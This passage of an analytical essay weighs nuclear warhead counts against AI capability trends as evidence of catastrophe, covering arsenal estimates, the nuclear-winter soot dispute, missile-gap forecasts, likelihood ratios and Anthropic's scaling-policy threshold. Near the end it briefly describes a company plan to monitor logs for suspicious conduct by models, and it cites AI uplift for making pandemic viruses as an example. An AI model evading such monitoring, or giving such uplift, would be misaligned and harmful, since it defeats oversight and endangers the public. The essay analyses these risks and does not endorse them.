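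The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives the same world total of 12,187 in its regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Kristensen and Korda lead both this count and SIPRI's, so the match is not independent confirmation. FAS lists 3,912 deployed warheads and SIPRI lists 4,012, because the FAS figure leaves out about 100 short-range US bombs at bases in Europe.

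| January 2026 | Deployed | In storage | Retired, awaiting dismantlement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| Seven other states | 446 | 1,199 | 80 | 1,725 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of them are on high alert. Stored warheads would need some preparation before use. These two groups make up the military stockpile of 9,745. Retired warheads are still intact but are no longer part of the stockpile.

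The totals look exact, but they are sums of rough estimates. Kristensen and colleagues describe the estimates for several countries as highly uncertain. A change from one year to the next may reflect better information rather than new weapons. SIPRI's estimate of the world stockpile rose by 131 warheads during 2025. Russia accounted for 91 of those, largely because SIPRI reassessed how many short-range warheads Russia already had.

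### What a count leaves open

None of these errors changes the main conclusion that the capacity to destroy a great many cities exists today, which can be established without projecting a trend. Even if the world total were off by 20% in either direction, there would still be between about 9,700 and 14,600 warheads.

Warhead counts measure the size of arsenals, not the chance that anyone will use them. The world had about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and now has less than a fifth as many, but that doesn't show that nuclear war has become four fifths less likely. The risk can rise during a crisis without any change in the number of warheads. Two counts of the same arsenals can also move in opposite directions. The world total is falling because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, while the stockpile that armed forces could use is growing.

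The warhead count also doesn't show how many weapons a war would involve. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, offers four scenarios for researchers to model, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It warns that the real number could be considerably higher or lower, depending on each side's choices. It also considers a country more likely to fire about half its arsenal than all of it, the assumption in some earlier studies.

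### What Hiroshima and Nagasaki show

Nuclear weapons have been used in war on only two cities, Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Estimates of the combined deaths by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000. The bombings showed that one weapon can destroy the centre of a city and kill tens of thousands of people. The explosive power of larger weapons is well understood from tests. The most numerous warhead in the US stockpile has a yield of 90 kilotons (90,000 tonnes of TNT), about six times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

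The two cities are much weaker evidence about a war with hundreds of detonations. In 1945 only one side had the bomb, and the rest of the world could send help and food. Hiroshima had a firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw in air from all sides, whereas Nagasaki had large fires but no firestorm, although its bomb was more powerful. That difference matters a great deal for the claim that a nuclear war could starve people on other continents.

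### Billions of deaths in a model

According to the theory of nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would rise above the rain that normally washes it out of the air. It would stay there for years, absorbing sunlight, so the ground would cool and crops would fail. In 2022, Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would run out of food. The first five scenarios in the table are wars between India and Pakistan. The last is a war involving the United States, its allies and Russia, and includes attacks on China.

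| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food after two years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 | 5,341 |

In every scenario, famine kills at least nine times as many people as the explosions do. Almost all of the "billions" of deaths therefore come from the famine estimate, the part of the calculation furthest from anything observed.

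Natural events support parts of the mechanism. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 cooled the climate enough to ruin harvests. Sunlight heated the smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 and lifted it high into the stratosphere, where it lasted for months. But those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot. The smallest war in the table produces 250 times that amount, and the largest produces 7,500 times.

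The largest war is also extreme in its use of weapons. Its 4,400 warheads are more than all nine nuclear-armed countries combined had deployed in January 2026, and more than twice as many as in the National Academies' largest scenario. They make up about 54% of the US and Russian stockpiles, which fits the review's judgement that half an arsenal is a likely share. But the combatants would have to take many of them out of storage and aim all 4,400 at cities.

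The death toll depends heavily on how people behave after the war. Xia and colleagues assume that international trade in food stops and that each country gives as many of its people as possible just enough to survive. In the version shown here, half the grain now fed to livestock goes to people. With 47 million tonnes of soot, this leaves 2.5 billion people without food. In the same models, there would be enough for everyone, even with that much soot, if countries shared food equally, wasted none and fed all the livestock grain to people. Such cooperation after a nuclear war is hard to imagine, but the difference between 2.5 billion deaths from famine and none comes from different assumptions about politics.

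### The dispute over soot

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, challenged an earlier step in the argument. They modeled the smallest of these wars, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly in the upper troposphere, between about 9 and 13 kilometres up, their climate model produced effects similar to those in earlier studies. When they simulated the fires themselves, the fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority never rose above about 12 kilometres, so the weather soon removed it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

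The two camps agree fairly well about what soot does once it is high enough in the atmosphere. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares their work and traces the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow an attack. Alan Robock, a co-author of the famine study, and colleagues objected that Reisner's team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, left out the heat that forming clouds release, and ended the simulation too early. Reisner's team had based its fuel estimate on a suburb of Atlanta, which is a poor model for a dense city in India or Pakistan.

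In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos researchers reported new simulations with a range of fuel loads and defended the wind speed and length of their original simulation. They agreed that the effect of clouds needed more research. They also conceded that their original simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centres, where most buildings are concrete. Their assumption that all the fuel turned into soot supports their case, because it overstates the amount of soot.

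The concession about the firestorm matters because firestorms are the fires most likely to lift soot above the weather. The Los Alamos result is plausible if modern concrete cities burn as Nagasaki did, but it may be much too low if they burn as Hiroshima did. The result is also for a hundred 15-kiloton weapons, which leaves open what would happen after thousands of 100-kiloton explosions. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), by a third group, reached an intermediate answer for the India–Pakistan war. It found that the soot would affect the climate for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work, and stressed large uncertainties.

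In its review, the National Academies committee did not choose between the camps. It did no modeling of its own and did not connect particular wars to particular outcomes. It traced the effects of nuclear war from the choice of targets through fire, smoke, climate and harvests to society, and concluded that uncertainty accumulates at each step. It found fires, their emissions and human behaviour especially uncertain. Past urban fires may be poor guides because building materials and fire safety have changed. Radioactive fallout was outside the committee's remit, so its review could not have provided a full estimate of deaths.

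Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally supported the theory, while those at the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons have criticised it. Ross thinks institutional interests help explain the division, since a first strike makes little sense if the resulting famine would also ruin the attacker. That is a good reason for the two groups to work together, which Ross says the weapons laboratories have avoided, but it isn't evidence of how high soot rises. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

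Even if the Los Alamos team is right, there is still reason to treat nuclear war as a catastrophe. Xia and colleagues estimate 27 million to 360 million direct deaths, before counting famine. These estimates also come from models, and the one for the smallest war assumes that each weapon, roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, kills an average of 270,000 people. That is more than the highest estimate for Hiroshima and Nagasaki together. But estimating the deaths in a hundred destroyed cities from what happened in two requires much less extrapolation than predicting a worldwide famine from burning cities.

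### The missile gap

People have also confused warhead counts with forecasts. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the gap was between planned US forces and an estimate of future Soviet ones.

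The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (May 1961) lists the rival projections US agencies had made the year before. The last row gives the estimates the intelligence agencies reached later with better evidence.

| Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers | 1961 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force projection | 200 | 700 |
| CIA projection | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy projection | 50 | 200 |
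| Later estimate | 10–25 | 105–120 |

The CIA's projection for 1961 was 6 to 15 times the actual number, and even the Army and Navy's was at least double it. The Air Force gave the highest numbers. It was responsible for US bombers and land-based long-range missiles, and stood to gain most from a larger programme.

Photographs from the first US spy satellites exposed the error. As late as September 1961, a CIA memorandum in the State Department's published records reported that opinions within the intelligence agencies ranged from "a few" missiles to 125, and called the current estimate of 50 to 100 launchers "probably too high". Later that month the agencies issued a new joint estimate, which the State Department published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). It cited new information and made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers.

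The projections failed partly because the agencies had little evidence. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird, 2013) describes poor early intelligence collection and a shortage of well-placed human sources inside the Soviet Union. Analysts filled the gap by reasoning about what Soviet leaders would want. One National Intelligence Estimate published by the State Department set out three possible Soviet missile programmes and judged when each could devastate American cities or threaten the bases of US bombers. But the fact that a goal made sense for the Soviet Union was weak evidence that it was pursuing that goal on schedule. The Soviet Union had deployed very few of its first ICBMs, which were huge and awkward to launch, and was waiting for a smaller successor.

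Another source of error, according to the CIA's *Talking Paper on Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), was the impression that early Soviet successes in missiles and space flight made on analysts, politicians and the public. The tests demonstrated real capability, but it was a mistake to infer from them how quickly the Soviet Union would build and deploy missiles. In April 1960 an interagency group reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site, although the estimate then in force projected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961.

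### When the forecasts ran too low

The Soviet Union built a large missile force, but later than forecasters in 1960 had expected. The agencies that had overestimated this force then underestimated it. In March 1963, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) found no evidence that the Soviets were trying to "outstrip or even match the US" in number of intercontinental weapons. According to a later estimate in the State Department's records, the Soviets had 105 to 120 ICBM launchers in operation that October. Nine years later they had about 1,527, compared with 1,054 in the United States.

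The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made these underestimates famous in 1974, in the journal *Foreign Policy*. He took 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that US defense secretaries had given Congress from 1962 onwards, and compared them with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The top of the forecast range exceeded the actual number only nine times, the middle twice and the bottom never. Wohlstetter used the result to attack the common belief that the Pentagon always exaggerated the Soviet threat and so drove an arms race.

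Critics objected that his record left out the most famous overestimate, the missile gap, because it began just afterwards, in 1962. He had also counted launchers and bombers, while some of the Pentagon's worst exaggerations were about other things, such as Soviet missile defences. The 51 forecasts were also not independent, because successive defense secretaries predicted the same build-up for overlapping years. A single misjudgement about Soviet plans in the mid-1960s could therefore produce a long run of errors in the same direction.

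Wohlstetter's figures still rule out a simple correction for bias. An analyst who learned from the missile gap to lower every projection would have done worse in the following decade. By then satellites could photograph missile silos under construction, which made the next year or two fairly predictable. But the photographs could not show how many more silos Soviet leaders would decide to build after that.

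## How much weight trend extrapolation deserves beside a warhead count

Premise 5 of the reply from trends puts a rising capability curve on a par with a count of existing weapons. To compare the two, one needs a measure of evidential weight, meaning how strongly a piece of evidence favours a claim over its denial. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

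A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless for deciding the claim. Updating a belief means multiplying its odds by the ratio. Someone who thinks a claim is 20% likely gives it odds of 1 to 4, and evidence with a ratio of 4 raises those odds to 1 to 1, or 50%.

How strong evidence is depends on the claim it is meant to support. A full car park outside a football ground is strong evidence that a match is on, but almost no evidence about who will win. Judging the strength of a warhead count therefore requires first stating what it is supposed to establish.

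### Three claims

We can consider three claims about each danger: that the capacity for catastrophe exists now, that it will exist at the end of 2030, and that a catastrophe will happen this century. The numbers below are invented but consistent with one another.

Someone who has no idea whether large nuclear arsenals exist might put the chance at 50%. If they do exist, there is perhaps a 95% chance that analysts would publish a total in the thousands. If they don't, SIPRI could arrive at 12,187 warheads only by misreading satellite images, treaty data and official declarations for decades, which might have a chance of one in 10,000. Such a count is therefore 9,500 times as likely if the arsenals exist, and this person should now be 99.99% sure that they do.

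The warhead count is also strong evidence about 2030. If there is a 0.1% chance that existing arsenals will be gone by then, and a 5% chance that states without arsenals would build them, the ratio is about 800.

The warhead count is much weaker evidence that a catastrophe will happen this century. Suppose the chance of one is 10% if the arsenals exist now and 1% if they don't. The newcomer, who thought the arsenals were as likely to exist as not, would raise their estimate from 5.5% to 10% on learning the count, which multiplies the odds by only 1.9. Most people already know about the arsenals, so the latest count should hardly change their estimate.

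Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that, by the end of 2030, an AI model will be able to guide a small group through making a pandemic virus. That includes a 5% chance that one already can. The evidence is that time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. The chance of seeing such a regular rise is perhaps 80% if a model will have the ability by the end of 2030. It might be 20% otherwise, because progress could well have stalled by now. The evidence therefore multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the 20% to 50%. The chance that a model already has the ability rises from 5% to 12.5%, which multiplies those odds by 2.7.

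Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 5% if the ability arrives by 2030 and 3% if it doesn't, since it could still arrive later. The trend raises the overall chance from 3.4% to 4.0%, a ratio of 1.2. Someone who thinks an early arrival is much more dangerous, because defences would not be ready, might use 10% and 2%, which would raise the overall chance from 3.6% to 6%, a ratio of 1.7.

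| Claim | Ratio for the warhead count | Ratio for the AI trend |
|---|---|---|
| The capacity exists now | 9,500 | 2.7 |
| It will exist at the end of 2030 | About 800 | 4 |
| A catastrophe will happen this century | 1.9 | 1.2 to 1.7 |

The figures in the bottom row are low because, in this example, the trend affects the chance of catastrophe only by changing the chance that the ability arrives by 2030. Whatever one assumes about the later steps, the ratio for catastrophe therefore can't exceed 4, and any doubt about whether the ability leads to harm pulls it towards 1.

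Most of the disagreement over trends is about the 20% chance of seeing the same rise if no dangerous ability were coming. A sceptic could point to the gap between tests and office work, or to the laboratory trial with novices, and argue that scores would probably have risen anyway, putting the figure at 50%. The ratio then falls to 1.6, and the starting probability, also 20%, rises only to 29%. The two sides can agree on every point on METR's chart and still disagree about this number. Another year of the same chart would do little to settle it, while a trial of whether AI helps people make a virus would do much more.

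### Five points of comparison

| | Warhead count | Capability trend |
|---|---|---|
| Present or future object | Weapons that exist now | Mostly abilities that don't exist yet |
| Directness of measurement | Analysts see launchers and infer the warheads on them | Testers see the model succeed or fail, but estimate many of the human times |
| Steps to a dangerous capacity | One: the weapons work, as tests have shown | Two: the trend continues, and success in tests carries over to the dangerous task |
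| Independence of sources | Declarations, treaty data and satellite images, but few analysts | Several tests, but mostly the same models and companies |
| Known record of error | Two recent estimates of Russia's stockpile differ by about 5% | Forecasts a year ahead have missed by a doubling or more |

The AI trend is based on more direct measurement than the warhead count. METR can run a model on a task and observe the result, while SIPRI has to estimate Russia's warheads without inspecting its missiles. If premise 5 were about what AI models can do in tests today, it would be fairly safe.

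The table makes the warhead count look more accurate than it should beside AI forecasts, because it compares an estimate of the present with forecasts of the future. Projections of Soviet missile numbers are a fairer comparison, and the CIA's projection for 1961 was at least six times too high. AI forecasters have mostly done better than that over a year or two, but far fewer of their forecasts have been tested.

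The main advantages of a warhead count are that the warheads already exist and that getting from the count to a dangerous capacity takes only one inference, which hundreds of test explosions have confirmed. Trend extrapolation takes two inferences, and both are still disputed. If each had an 80% chance of being right, the conclusion would have a 64% chance, without accounting for motives, safeguards or defences.

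### Whether the trend measures are independent

Someone who argues from trends can point out that compute, benchmark scores and time horizons have all risen together. If each had a likelihood ratio of 4 and the three were independent, the combined ratio would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which would raise a 20% chance to 94%.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, once we know whether the claim is true, one measure gives no further information about the others. Suppose the dangerous ability is not coming, but there is a 20% chance that companies have been training hard for the kind of task that appears in tests. If they have, benchmark scores, time horizons and training compute would all rise together. The chance of all three rising is then 20%, not 0.8% (20% cubed). If the three would also rise together in the world where the ability is coming, the combined ratio is still 4, and the answer is 50%.

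The real measures are much closer to this second case. More training compute is one of the causes of higher scores, so the two are bound to rise together. Under Cotra's definition of effective compute, training compute is a component of capability, not separate evidence for it. The benchmark and horizon charts also cover many of the same models, built by the same few companies.

The measures have different weaknesses. A mistake in METR's timing of human experts can't affect the Epoch index, and a faulty science question can't affect METR's horizons. The agreement between the measures is therefore good evidence that the rise is not an artefact of one bad test. It is much weaker evidence that the rise extends to dangerous work, because companies can train a model on any task that a program can grade, and all the measures share this weakness, which matters most for dangerous work.

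Forecasts based on the measures have the same problem. Sarma and colleagues describe expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as independent methods, and think the evidence is stronger because all three have shifted towards earlier dates, though they add that the methods share significant limitations. The methods seem less independent than that, because surveyed researchers and market traders read the same charts as the modellers, and one another's forecasts.

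More independent evidence comes from laboratory trials with novices, companies' records of their own agents at work, and tests of real hacking. The results are less tidy than the trend charts, and some have contradicted them, which is a good reason to trust the results when they match the charts.

### The case for equal weight

The best argument for giving capability trends and warhead counts equal weight starts from the bottom row of the first table. Neither a warhead count nor a capability curve shows that anyone will do harm with what it measures. Both need further premises about decisions, accidents and defences before they are evidence about catastrophe, and with those premises added the two ratios are similar. A sceptic who accepts the warhead count as a reason to fear nuclear war, but dismisses the trend because it leaves steps to be argued, is applying a double standard.

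Nuclear planners also acted on projections. Frisch and Peierls urged Britain to start work on a bomb before anyone had built one, and the United States planned its forces around forecasts of Soviet missiles. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners still work this way. Planners may disagree about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they prepare for one without waiting for an agreed probability.

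The first half of this argument is right that a warhead count and a capability trend are about equally weak evidence of catastrophe this century, but the count is much stronger evidence that the capacity for catastrophe exists. Once the warheads have been counted, nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether they will be used, while the trend leaves open whether the capacity will exist at all. People also fear nuclear war mainly for reasons other than the count, including what happened at Hiroshima, what the tests showed and how close some crises came. A comparison that relies on that fear but omits this evidence makes the trend look stronger than it is.

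The planners' conduct shows that a projection can be worth acting on, which is enough to support the weak version of the reply. It doesn't show that they considered a projection as good as a count. US intelligence agencies abandoned their missile-gap forecasts in 1961 because they gave more weight to satellite photographs.

### The case against equal weight

If all AI progress stopped tomorrow, an ability projected for 2030 might never arrive, but the 12,187 warheads would still exist. Concern about the warheads therefore doesn't depend on a theory of technological progress.

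This is decisive for claims about the present, where premise 5 fails. It has less force for claims about the future, because using today's count to predict a later year assumes that the number will stay about the same, which is also a projection. The 1963 count of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers, used as a forecast for 1972, would have been too low by a factor of about 13 to 15. A count is strong evidence about the near future only when the number changes slowly, as the world's total of warheads does now. AI capability changes quickly, so a measurement of what models can do this month would be a poor substitute for the trend.

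Some AI abilities, such as finding flaws in widely used cryptography, would also remain if progress stopped, but the evidence for them comes from demonstrations rather than the trend.

Another objection is that comparing AI to nuclear weapons misleads even if each kind of evidence gets the right weight. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* argues that likening AI to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack encourages all-or-nothing arms-race thinking. It suggests comparing AI to nuclear winter instead, in which damage spreads through global systems in complex and uncertain ways. This is a good suggestion as a point about evidence. The estimate that a nuclear winter would kill billions through famine depends on a chain of models, as any forecast of AI catastrophe does, so it is a closer match for an extrapolated trend than SIPRI's table of warheads.

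### Company thresholds that respond to forecasts

AI companies already have rules for acting before a danger is proved. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, setting out how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Most of these plans are voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has a threshold that a forecast alone can meet.

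Anthropic will treat its threshold for the automation of AI research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically. For the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend, if it continued, must be likely to accelerate progress further.

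Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. If a normal year brings three times the training compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means two normal years of progress in one, or 81-fold growth. If compute still only tripled, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. This threefold speedup is the upper end of Cotra's estimate of how much algorithmic progress would have to accelerate.

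Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed as it prepared to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later Cotra, reading METR's report on the company, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, Anthropic reported that it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

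One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

Under this rule an expectation has the same effect as an observation. Anthropic doesn't say how sure it must be, so "expect" could mean 55% or 95%. An early version of the policy tried to be more exact, calling for tests with a sixfold safety margin for further scaling. In its policy changelog, Anthropic (2026) admits that its techniques could not give confident predictions and that it had relied partly on rough ones. The next version asked for informal estimates instead. In the notes to the July 2026 version, Anthropic concedes that the current threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."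 The weight it gives to a forecast is therefore a matter of judgement that outsiders can't recalculate.

Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, which is a good reason to let expectations count. Zinner notes that by the time a benchmark chart shows faster progress, the research behind the new models is already finished. A company that noticed one acceleration only afterwards can't safely always wait for the chart.

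Outsiders should give Anthropic's determination much less weight than the company does, because they can't see the forecasts behind it and the company may have other motives for announcing it. *Anthropic警示* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, mentions the sceptical view that a prospectus is also advertising, and that a claim to be close to self-improving AI may be part of the sales pitch. Companies also have legal reasons to list risks that may never materialise. If Anthropic had an 80% chance of making the announcement when the threshold was met and a 40% chance when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio would be 2. Readers can't simply multiply that ratio by the one for METR's own estimate of a doubled pace, because METR worked from Anthropic's internal data and the two aren't independent.

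### Cheap and costly precautions

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training models. The company plans to log all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious conduct by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and tests meant to find more weaknesses in its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It will report on all this and have at least one outside expert review the reports.

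The policy commits Anthropic to delay development in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. Anthropic would also strongly consider a pause in other cases. So a committed delay does require stronger evidence than less drastic measures, but the extra evidence is about competitors rather than the danger.

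Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that the company will not slow the frontier on its own. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the policy's February rewrite, predicts that the move away from "hard commitments" will upset some people, but notes that Anthropic could always revise those commitments.

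A simple calculation supports requiring less evidence for less burdensome precautions. Suppose avoiding a catastrophe is worth 100 units and a precaution would certainly avoid it. Record-keeping with a burden of 1 unit is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, while a permanent halt with a burden of 30 units is worthwhile only above 30%. Someone who initially puts the chance at 5% needs no further evidence to begin keeping records, but needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 to support the halt. A trend with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise their estimate to 17%, which is too low to justify the halt.

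A halt is easier to justify if it can be reversed. Suppose a year is long enough to find out whether the danger is real. If it isn't, the halt can end then, with a loss of 3 units. If it is, the halt continues and loses the full 30, but still saves a net 70. The halt is therefore worthwhile at any chance of danger above about 4%, and the person who starts at 5% should support it even without the trend. By the same logic, Gans's planner adopts a technology at a higher probability of harm if the technology is reversible.

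A precaution can be reversible in principle but not in practice. Anthropic can stop keeping logs whenever it likes, but a company that pauses for a year can't get its lead back by starting again. A year may also be too short to learn anything. The figure of 100 units for the loss is a guess. If the loss were a million units, the permanent halt would be worthwhile at a chance of 0.003%, which is too small for any trend to confirm or refute. For dangers on that scale, the evidence hardly affects the answer, which depends almost entirely on the value someone puts on the loss.

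Sarma and colleagues recommend timing each measure by the kind of evidence it needs. Safety and security measures should follow changes in capability, while help for displaced workers can wait for observed effects on jobs. They also want planners to agree in advance on observable triggers for rethinking their assumptions, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks by itself. METR's latest time horizon is about one working week at a 50% success rate, so a two-week horizon is one doubling away, which would take under four months at the recent pace or seven months at the old one. The trigger itself is a demonstration, but planners can use the trend to decide when to have their plans ready.
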